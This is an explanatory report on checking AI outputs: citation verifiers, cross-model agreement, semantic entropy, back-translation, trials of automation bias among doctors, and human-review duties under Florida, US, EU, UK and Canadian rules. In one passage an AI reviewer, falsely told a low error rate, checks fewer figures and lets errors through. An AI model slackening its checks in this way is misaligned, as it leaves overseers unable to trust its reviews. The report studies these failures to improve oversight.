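A lookup tool first searches for the paper. The tool in *CheckIfExist* (2026) queries three scholarly databases and returns results within seconds. Here it finds a 2021 paper by Osei and Grant, "Home visits and hospital admission in childhood asthma: a trial", and must then check whether this is the cited work.

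Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, scored possible matches out of 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year match

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of distinct words across both, here 8/10. One of the two cited authors matches, and so does the year, so the score is 48 + 10 + 20 = 78. Naser classed references scoring 80 or more as confirmed and those scoring 65 to 79 as probable, but the main results count everything below 80 as invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of invented references, at 56.8%, but its rate falls to 22.8% if probable matches count as real. In a second check of 75 probable matches, 71 were genuine papers.

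The next step is to open the paper. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a system that downloads the cited work if it is free to read, finds the passage closest to the claim and gives a verdict with an explanation. If the trial found similar admissions in both groups, the system should report that the paper contradicts the chatbot's claim. If the paper is behind a paywall, the system should report that it could not check the claim. Even a correct verdict cannot show that the trial was well run or that its results apply to this clinic's patients.

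Many tools only look up whether a reference exists, which can miss most of the bad ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) examined 5,140 citations of legal provisions by 15 models without search. Only 1.6% of the provisions did not exist, but 45.2% were real and did not support the claim, so a lookup would have caught about one bad citation in 30. An LLM judge classified the citations. A legal expert and two students checked a sample and agreed with the judge in 91% of cases about whether an answer contained a bad citation.

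People also cite sources that do not support their claims. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a 2017 review that put the rate of such errors in published papers at 14.5%, so a tool that checks whether sources support claims will find many mistakes not caused by AI.

### False alarms about real references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five tools on 104 references they had already checked by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had a problem, such as a wrong title or an identifier that led nowhere.

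| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. At those rates, if 10 references in a list of 1,000 were false, it would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 500 real ones. The references came from only three documents, and the tools are sensitive to formatting, so the rates could be quite different for other documents.

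Such false alarms led one researcher to withdraw a result. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. In November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) repeated the audit using the papers' source files instead of PDFs and found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations flagged in the first audit was invented. The original program had often joined a reference's identifier to the text that followed it in the PDF, so lookups of real identifiers failed.

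Nine of the 13 invented references combined false details with details from real papers. Two of the nine had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so a tool that checked only identifiers would have passed them. Comparing authors' names automatically exposed only two of the nine, so someone still had to read the entries. The comparison missed the others partly because their altered titles often kept the search from finding the real paper.

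### Correcting references before the user sees them

Rao and colleagues found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten systems had probably never existed, and they also tested a way to correct them. The two research agents tested, which search in several steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search.

The researchers' tool, urlhealth, requests each linked page and looks for an archived copy if the page is missing. It labels the link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. Three models answered 435 questions with access to the tool and could replace any link that failed.

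| Model | Failed links without the tool | Failed links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

With the small model GPT-5-nano, 7.5% of links still failed because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of the links the three larger models proposed, often because a website blocked automated visitors. Most of those pages opened in a normal browser. The experiment did not include the research agents, and it measured only whether pages exist, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with any live page, even one with no information about the claim.

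Correcting bibliographic details works best when the model copies as few of them as possible. Rao and Callison-Burch had models revise their references against database records, which raised the share of entirely correct references from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision fixed 57.9% of the references with one or two wrong details, but only 2 of the 14 in which the model had described a different paper.

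Szeider had a program copy each record straight from the database into the reference list. This produced a perfect entry 82.7% of the time, compared with 47.1% when the model copied the record itself and 28.2% when it had only web search. But the model still chose the wrong paper in about 16% of cases, and lookups won't catch that error if the record was copied correctly.

### When several models agree

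Agreement between models can help identify real references. Naser asked ten small and mid-sized models for references without web search. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more models gave. Repetition by a single model helped too. Of the references that a model gave in at least two of three attempts, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave once.

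These figures may be too high, because in some prompts the models chose papers from a list and could agree on real titles without recalling any. Naser's total apparently includes those prompts, since only 41.7% of all the references were invented, compared with 74.1% when models had to recall recent papers and 55.0% when they had to recall classic ones. Keeping only the references that models agree on also discards real papers that only one model cites.

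Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, including the number of authors, the year and the length of the journal's name. Its AUC was 0.876, which means that it would rate a random invented reference as more suspicious than a random real one 87.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On references from models left out of its training, the average AUC was 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi-K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. The classifier can help people choose which references to look up first, but it cannot show that a reference exists.

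Checking whether two models agree works fairly well for references, because there are so many possible titles that two models that are both guessing will rarely invent the same one. Many other questions have only one or two plausible wrong answers. For example, if an appeal deadline changes from 28 days to 14 and both models learned the old deadline, they will agree on 28 days.

Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so shared errors may remain a problem as models improve.

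Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims pass both models. With a correlation of 0.26, about 2.2% do, more than four times as many.

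Using models from different developers may do little to avoid this. In tests of 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing different model families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% when the models' judgements were read another way. The second model's accuracy matters at least as much as who developed it.

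Asking models about both a statement and its opposite can expose some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both have made a mistake. The check misses models that accept the false statement and reject the true one.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a well-known check that needs only one model. The program asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, so "14 days" and "two weeks" count as one answer. In a simple version, p is the share of answers in each group, and the program calculates

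H = −Σ p log p

The table shows the result for ten answers, using natural logarithms.

| Answers in each group | Calculation | H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −(1 × log 1) | 0 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 | 1.03 |

If a model is asked for an appeal deadline ten times and answers 14 days five times, 28 days three times and 30 days twice, the high entropy suggests that it is guessing. If it answers 28 days all ten times, the entropy is zero, even if the real deadline is 14 days. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, so it does not cover mistakes that a model has learned.

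*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when Llama 3 8B, a small model, answered questions about supplied passages, it gave the same answer all ten times in about 12% of its hallucinations. The paper's remedy is to train the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) instead looks for repeated errors by measuring how strongly the model's internal calculations react to small changes. This requires access to the model's parameters, which customers of most commercial models do not have.

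Rewording the question is a simpler check. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that become right when the question is reworded from those that recur however it is worded. Rewording can expose only the first kind. The paper calls the recurring errors "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary errors, so a buyer should ask which kind a product claims to detect.

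### Back-translation and quality estimation

Back-translation means translating a translated text back into its original language and comparing the result with the original. A person or a model can make the comparison. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), a model scores the back-translated text from 0 to 100 and lists any changes, additions and omissions.

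Translating a text back into its original language can miss errors. The asylum seeker's "mi jefe", which a tool mistranslated as "my boss", would pass this check, because "my boss" translates back into Spanish as "mi jefe". The check would also miss a wrong choice between "he" and "she" in a translation from Dari, which uses one pronoun for both. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, notes that separate errors in the two directions can cancel out.

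Back-translation reveals most errors. For *AskQE* (2025), researchers planted errors in translations and had GPT-4 judge whether they were still recognisable after back-translation. GPT-4 judged that about 90% of altered meanings and 87% of omissions were still recognisable. At those rates, even a careful reader of the back-translation would miss about one omission in eight.

Back-translation suits outgoing medical instructions better than incoming testimony. A nurse whose English instructions are translated into Somali can read the English back-translation. An official who receives a Pashto statement translated into English cannot read the Pashto back-translation. The witness could check it, but only if someone shows it to them.

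Quality estimation predicts a translation's score by comparing it directly with the original, without needing a correct translation. Developers usually train such systems on translations that people have rated. *AskQE* instead describes a method in which a model answers questions from the original and from the back-translation, and a program compares the answers. If the translation of an action plan omits the line about rescue medicine, a question about when to take the medicine should get different answers. The check can find the omission only if one of the questions covers it.

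*INVAR-Agri* (2026) summarises earlier studies of how these checks help users. In one study, physicians caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often with back-translation than with quality estimation. In another, back-translation made 52 users more confident but did not improve their translations. A patient depends on the single sentence about the dose, but back-translation scores agreed with human ratings much better for whole systems than for single sentences.

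*IndicDBBench* (2026) found that scores depended more on how predictable the text was than on translation quality. A standard leaflet may therefore score better than an equally well translated account of an arrest.

### Links from a summary to its source

A source-linked summary links each sentence to the lines of the transcript or record it came from. A program can then flag any sentence that its linked lines do not support. A caseworker can also click on a doubtful date and read the original answer, which users of the Home Office's pilot summaries could not do.

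Links make it much easier to catch an invented brother or an estimate turned into an exact number. They work less well when a witness corrects an earlier answer. If a man first says that soldiers arrested him in March and later changes this to May, a link to the first answer appears to confirm the wrong month. The program needs to search the rest of the transcript for anything that contradicts the sentence.

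Linking each sentence of a summary to the part of the transcript that supports it does not reveal omitted facts. Listing every part of the transcript without a link would produce far too many warnings. If an interview has 400 answers and the summary draws on 60, the list would contain the other 340, one of which may describe torture. It is more practical to check every transcript with the same questions, such as whether the applicant mentioned detention, threats or injuries, or made a correction, and then look for each answer in the summary. This still misses important facts that nobody thought to ask about.

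### When to abstain or ask a person

Most of these checks produce a score, so an organisation has to choose the threshold at which the system abstains or passes the case to a person. If a check estimates that an output has a probability p of containing an error, review is worth its cost when

p > cost of a review ÷ cost of a missed error

If a review costs £20 and a missed error costs £1,000 to put right, any output with more than a 2% chance of error should go to a reviewer, assuming the reviewer would find the error. A wrongful deportation cannot sensibly be priced, so a person should check any testimony that could decide a case, whatever its score. To convert an entropy score such as 1.03 into a chance of error, the organisation first has to find out how often answers with that score are wrong, using outputs it has already checked by hand.

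When errors are rare, even a good check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 translations contain a critical error, and a check catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the other translations. Reviewers then receive 18 translations with critical errors and 98 without. Those reviews take time, delay people waiting for a decision, and may lead staff to dismiss warnings.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested two risk scores on 3,000 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Reviewing the 600 translations that back-translation rated riskiest would have caught 139 major errors, or 67.1% of the total. The other 461 had no major errors. Reviewing the riskiest 600 on a second score, based partly on how unfamiliar the original passage was, would have caught 147, but 128 of these were the same errors. About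 49 major errors were outside the riskiest 600 on both scores. The sample contained extra high-risk passages, so results on ordinary text could differ.

An agreement threshold can also let through most of the errors when a model is consistently wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests in which models answered each difficult science question 50 times. The table shows what would happen if a system accepted every answer that a model gave at least 80% of the time.

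| Model | Answers accepted | Wrong among those accepted | Wrong answers accepted per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 17 |

GPT-4.1 repeated itself most and would have passed the most errors. These models are now old and the questions were unusually hard, but the test shows why an organisation should set a new threshold whenever it changes its model.

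### Safety filters in different languages

A safety filter gives a question or an answer a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the answer, adds a warning or alerts a person. When the same message scores lower in one language than in another, a single threshold gives speakers of the lower-scoring language less protection. For example, a description of chest pain might score 0.9 in English and 0.5 in Pashto. With a threshold of 0.7, only the English speaker gets the warning. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 for everyone could block many harmless English questions.

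Differences this large are plausible. A filter built on the urgency ratings in Ticona and Anastasopoulos's test would have alerted somebody to the gas leak in English but not in Amharic. In the Taraaz test, Gemini sometimes refused to list herbal remedies for chest pain, but only in English. That study compared finished answers, so it cannot show whether a separate filter failed or the model itself was less cautious in other languages.

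An organisation can set a separate filter threshold for each language, using messages that native speakers have written and rated. Translating every message into English before filtering would allow a single threshold, but the filter would miss any danger that the translation had softened. The organisation should count both missed dangers and false alarms in each language, because a filter that blocks nearly everything in Pashto would miss few dangers but leave Pashto speakers without help.

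## Human review and the rules that require it

Many rules rely on a person to check what a language model produces, but in experiments reviewers often miss the errors. When researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of them. Reviewers seem to do better when they can easily compare the output with its source, or when a warning points to the doubtful answers. Most rules make somebody responsible for the check but don't ensure that the reviewer has an easy way to compare or a warning.

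### What a reviewer needs

A caseworker needs the interview transcript to check an asylum summary, and a reviewer has to read Pashto to check a translation from it. A doctor with two minutes cannot compare a discharge summary with a 40-page record. Reviewers also need the authority to reject the output, because a clerk who spots an invented case achieves little if the lawyer files the document anyway.

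A signature shows only that somebody accepted the text. An officer had verified the letter that wrongly listed another occupation's duties as Kémy Adé's. Fox and colleagues found errors in nearly a third of the AI scribe notes they audited. They observe that the usual reassurance about scribes is that a clinician signs every note.

An organisation can get better evidence by recording whether reviewers opened the source, how long they spent and what they changed. It can also plant known errors in the outputs they review, count how many they find and remove the rest before anyone acts on them. Planted errors can help show whether a reviewer who approved 500 outputs in a row received 500 good ones or stopped reading.

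### When the model's advice is wrong

The clearest test of automation bias with a language model is a randomised trial from summer 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025). The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the model's unaltered recommendations, and for the other half the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

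Doctors with unaltered advice from the model scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. Using the model was optional, but about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The comparison group had correct recommendations for all six cases, so some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. A third group working without the model would have separated the two effects. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice.

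Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not involve a language model, and the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the later ones.

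Doctors also miss errors when they edit a draft. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but the comparison is weak because only four replies had errors.

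Citations can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer questions on their own. The doctors then saw an answer from a retrieval system built on Llama-4 Scout, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 correct ones.

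| Starting point | What the doctor did | A source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right | Adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong | Kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors had good reason to value supporting sources. When most raters thought a source supported the model's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But in the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors usually abandoned a right answer. The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random. Harder questions may have led to more convincing sources and also made doctors less certain.

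### What helps reviewers

A warning about a particular answer can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained to use AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three models of different families, shown with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

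The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The lights would probably work less well on ordinary errors than on planted ones, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Asking reviewers to form a view before they see the output should make disagreements easier to notice, but the evidence is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to a judgement first, or temporarily withholding information, has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three similar interventions failed when 373 people used AI recommendations to judge whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first but still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when the model was wrong.

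*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared showing 70 American doctors a customised GPT-4's opinion before or after they gave their own. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors using conventional resources alone scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right, so the trial mainly measured how well doctors used good advice.

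In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat. Judging by the transcripts, these answers seem to have influenced the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent. Doctors can get a more independent second opinion by asking for the model's answer before revealing their own.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A link from a date in a summary to the line in the transcript makes the date easier to check than searching the transcript would, but a doctor often still has to work through the case to judge a paragraph defending a diagnosis.

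Review worked well in a trial of software that helps pathologists read images of lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the software's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assessments, and that pathologists were misled into adopting a wrong prediction in 12. The pathologists were specialists and could check the predictions against the tissue images.

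Time pressure can weaken even that kind of review. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, experts replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one in about 7% of 560 assessments. Time pressure did not change that rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Neither pathology study tested a language model.

Clinicians also filter out many bad drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automatic checker to count errors in 1,570 drafts. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Clinicians were good at rejecting replies that named the wrong patient or left a question unanswered. But the drafts they used failed to tell a patient to seek more urgent care slightly more often than the discarded ones did.

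### How many errors get past review

In the Home Office pilot, specialists removed 9% of the interview summaries. If the same share of 10,000 summaries were faulty and reviewers caught 70% of those 900, 270 faulty summaries would remain.

The time allowed changes that figure. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects:

share of errors found = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

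V is the number of minutes spent checking, and κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error. If ten minutes are enough to find 70% of the faulty summaries, κ is about 8.3. Caseworkers in the pilot saved 23 minutes per case, but specialists had checked the summaries for them. The last column subtracts the reviewer's time from those 23 minutes.

| Minutes per summary | Faulty summaries caught | Faulty summaries left | Reviewers' hours | Minutes still saved per case |
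|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 707 | 333 | 21 |
| 5 | 45% | 493 | 833 | 18 |
| 10 | 70% | 270 | 1,667 | 13 |
| 20 | 91% | 81 | 3,333 | 3 |
| 30 | 97% | 24 | 5,000 | −7 |

With 20 minutes of checking, the tool saves almost no time, and with 30 the work takes longer than it would without the tool. The formula probably underestimates the time needed to find omissions, which a reviewer can find only by going through the transcript. That took about 72 minutes in the pilot without the tool, three times what the tool saved. Checking may also offset the time saved on messages to patients. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that AI drafts did not consistently save clinicians work and could add to their editing.

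A second reader who also catches 70% would reduce the 270 faulty summaries missed by the first to 81, if the two readers miss different errors. But a second reader who sees the first one's signature may check less carefully, and if they catch only 30%, 189 remain.

Reviewers also check less when they think the model is better than it is. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, which checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company accounts. When Lijo told it that the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none. People may behave differently, but an organisation should be wary of quoting a supplier's accuracy claims to the staff who check the supplier's product.

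Lijo also gives a way to decide whether the remaining errors cancel the benefit:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per case ÷ extra errors per case

With ten minutes of checking, the tool saves time overall only if each remaining faulty summary causes less than about eight hours of extra work on average (13 ÷ 0.027, or about 480 minutes). Many will cause none, because they don't change the decision, but one unnecessary appeal could easily take officials, lawyers and a judge longer than that. The calculation assumes that caseworkers make no such errors without the tool, and it counts only time, not the harm to someone wrongly deported.

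### Who has to check what

The table gives the main duties in early December 2026.

| Setting | Who must act | What they must do | What can follow if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida courts | Anyone who signs a filing | Vouch that the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited | Reprimand, costs, contempt or dismissal |
| US immigration courts | The translator | Certify competence and an accurate translation | The judge may reject the document or give it little weight |
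| US healthcare with federal funding | A qualified human translator | Review machine translations of critical text | A federal investigation and possible loss of funding |
| EU asylum authorities and courts, from 2 December 2027 | The authority using a high-risk system | Assign competent people with the power to overrule it | Enforcement by regulators; each country decides whether to fine public bodies |
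| UK government | The department | Keep meaningful human control and publish a record of the tool | No fixed penalty, but a court can review the decision |
| Canadian federal government | The department | Assess the system's impact, give notice and involve people according to the risk | Internal government measures or review by a court |

### Court filings

Florida's rule took effect on 15 June 2026 and, under the Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026) orders, applies to people representing themselves as well as to lawyers. The orders also replaced several local courts' requirements that filers disclose their use of AI, and banned new ones. A column in the NY Daily Record (2026) called it a bit surreal that anyone had to write down a duty to cite real cases.

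The rule covers every false citation, including those that people copy from one another, and does not require courts to decide what counts as AI. But without disclosure, an opponent has less warning that a document needs careful checking. In *AA v SSHD*, a British judge learned that ChatGPT had been used only because its offer of further help was still in the text.

Signers also vouch that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause on citations lacks this qualification, so an honest mistake could breach it, although judges can choose not to penalize it. A tenant without a lawyer therefore has to verify cases without the databases that lawyers use. The orders also do not specify whether a real case is "accurately cited" when the court decided something other than what the document claims.

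Florida's duty is narrower than the one in US federal courts, where Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules requires a reasonable inquiry into both the facts and the law. In England, the High Court warned lawyers in June 2025 that they must check AI research against authoritative sources. Legal databases now help somewhat with these checks. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis at first imported the invented *Varghese* decision from the *Mata* ruling as if it were real, but now put warnings on rulings that discuss invented citations.

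### Certified and reviewed translations

A federal regulation (8 CFR 1003.33) requires an English translation of every foreign-language document submitted in US immigration court. The translator must sign a statement that they are competent to translate the document and that the translation is true and accurate to the best of their abilities. A person who doesn't read Pashto can't honestly sign that statement for ChatGPT's translation of a Pashto document.

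However, a "certified" translation does not need a professional translator. A bilingual relative can skim a machine translation and sign a certificate that does not have to mention the machine. The certificate gives the court someone to question, but it would not by itself have revealed that "I" had become "we".

American healthcare has a stricter rule. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The US health department's 2024 regulation under that section requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. Discharge instructions nearly always meet at least one of these conditions.

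A hospital that prints an unreviewed Somali translation of a medicine plan therefore breaks the rule. But professional translations usually take days, and the patient is about to go home. Handing out only the English sheet may also break the rule, which requires reasonable steps to give patients meaningful access. A hospital can reduce the problem by having translators approve its standard sheets in advance and an interpreter explain anything specific to the patient.

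### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's high-risk list, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including systems that assess the reliability of evidence. It also covers systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law. The duties for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

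The Act's duties apply from December 2027 to systems for emergency triage of patients, which it lists separately, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. A general chatbot that its developer does not market for medical use may fall outside both groups, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now support the development of AI literacy, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

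Once the high-risk duties apply, authorities will have to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers will have to design systems so that these people can stay aware of automation bias and can reject the output. These requirements cover most of what a reviewer needs, but awareness alone may not help much, since the doctors misled in Pakistan had also been trained.

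Some disputes will be about whether a tool is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work and do not materially influence the decision, and a supplier could argue that a summary is preparatory. But in one example, the European Commission treats a tool that extracts facts, finds similar cases and suggests text for judges as high-risk, because its combined output may materially influence the outcome. A tool that only summarises an interview does less, but it can still determine which facts an official notices.

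The Act's transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. They require a chatbot to make clear that it is a machine, but they would not require anyone to tell an asylum seeker that an official had read an AI summary of the interview.

### Government decisions in Britain and Canada

Britain relies mostly on guidance. The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, calls for meaningful human control at the right stages, and a separate standard requires central departments to publish records of many of their algorithmic tools. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office told Parliament it had not followed the Playbook's principles for its two asylum tools. The Home Office referred to the pilots, which came before the Playbook, but the full rollouts came after it. Neither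 tool was in the public register in June 2026.

Alsherif and Deen also say that caseworkers do not have to check the AI's output against the original. The minister has said caseworkers must read all the evidence. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it line by line with the summary.

General public law may require more than the guidance. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* describes an 84-page opinion by three barristers, commissioned by Open Rights Group. They argue that asylum seekers have a right to know that AI is involved and to see the summary. They add that the Home Office may have a heightened duty to investigate how accurate the tools are before using them, and that a decision based on a false summary could be unlawful because of a material error of fact. The opinion is not a ruling,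 and the Home Office could reply that the caseworker, who has the full transcript, makes the decision.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is more specific. It covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who make them. Departments must assess each system's likely impact, and systems with a higher impact need more human involvement, explanation and outside review. The immigration department said that generative AI had only helped to process Adé's application. Most of the directive's protections depend on whether that counts as support.

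### What the person harmed can do

Telling people that AI was used is easy, but it does not show them the error. Adé could recognise the mistake because the letter listed the wrong duties. A letter that disclosed the use of AI but said only that her experience was insufficient would have forced her to guess what had gone wrong.

Showing applicants the summary before the decision is more useful. A man who reads that soldiers arrested him in March can point out that he corrected the date to May, and the caseworker can quickly fix it. The summary would have to be in a language he reads, or an interpreter would have to read it to him, which adds time and another chance of mistranslation. Asylum seekers in Britain can already correct the interview record, so the Home Office could add the summary to the same process.

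Existing rights to see and correct records offer only partial protection against these errors. UK data protection law lets people request and correct information about themselves, but an exemption allows the Home Office to restrict these rights when using them would prejudice immigration control. American patients can ask a doctor to amend a false entry from an AI scribe. If the doctor refuses because the record seems accurate, the patient can add a statement of disagreement.

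Asking the same office to reconsider is usually the quickest way to correct a wrong decision. This works well for a plain error, such as attributing another person's job duties to the applicant, but less well when an official has already concluded that the applicant is lying. An appeal goes to an independent judge, who in British asylum cases can hear the applicant again and decide the facts afresh. Many people refused residence in Canada can only ask the Federal Court to review whether the decision was lawful and reasonable. If they win, the court usually sends the application back to the department for a new decision.

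Compensation comes last and is hardest to get. An injured patient generally has to prove that somebody was careless and that this caused the injury, which is difficult without a record of what the model produced. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, injured people will not have to prove carelessness, but they will still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The directive covers injury and damaged property, so it does not help somebody who lost a visa.

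### Whether to suspend the tools or improve them

Alsherif and Deen want the Home Office to suspend both asylum tools immediately and to publish its assessments of their effects on privacy and equality. They point out that claimants have a lot to lose and cannot see or correct the summaries. While the tools stay in use, each faulty summary can affect a decision that takes months to undo.

Suspending the tool would also make applicants wait longer, generally without permission to work. If it produced 70,000 summaries in four months, as Open Rights Group estimates, and each saved 23 minutes, caseworkers would need about 27,000 more hours over the same period, roughly the work of 50 full-time staff. But the pilot did not establish that the time savings would last, and wrong refusals also cause delays through appeals.

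The Home Office could also keep the tool but require caseworkers to read the full transcript before they refuse a claim, since an omission from the summary rarely harms someone whose claim succeeds. A colleague who has not seen the summary would be a better reader, because a caseworker who has already decided to refuse may read mainly for confirmation. The extra reading would use up some of the time saved, but only in cases where an error could send somebody back to danger.

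The case for suspending machine translation is weaker when people would get no translation instead. A hospital that switches it off may leave Spanish-speaking parents with instructions in English. In the Seattle test, machine translation came much closer to professional translation in Spanish than in Somali. A hospital with results like these could pay for more interpreters, stop using the tool for Somali, and keep it for Spanish with a translator reviewing the text.
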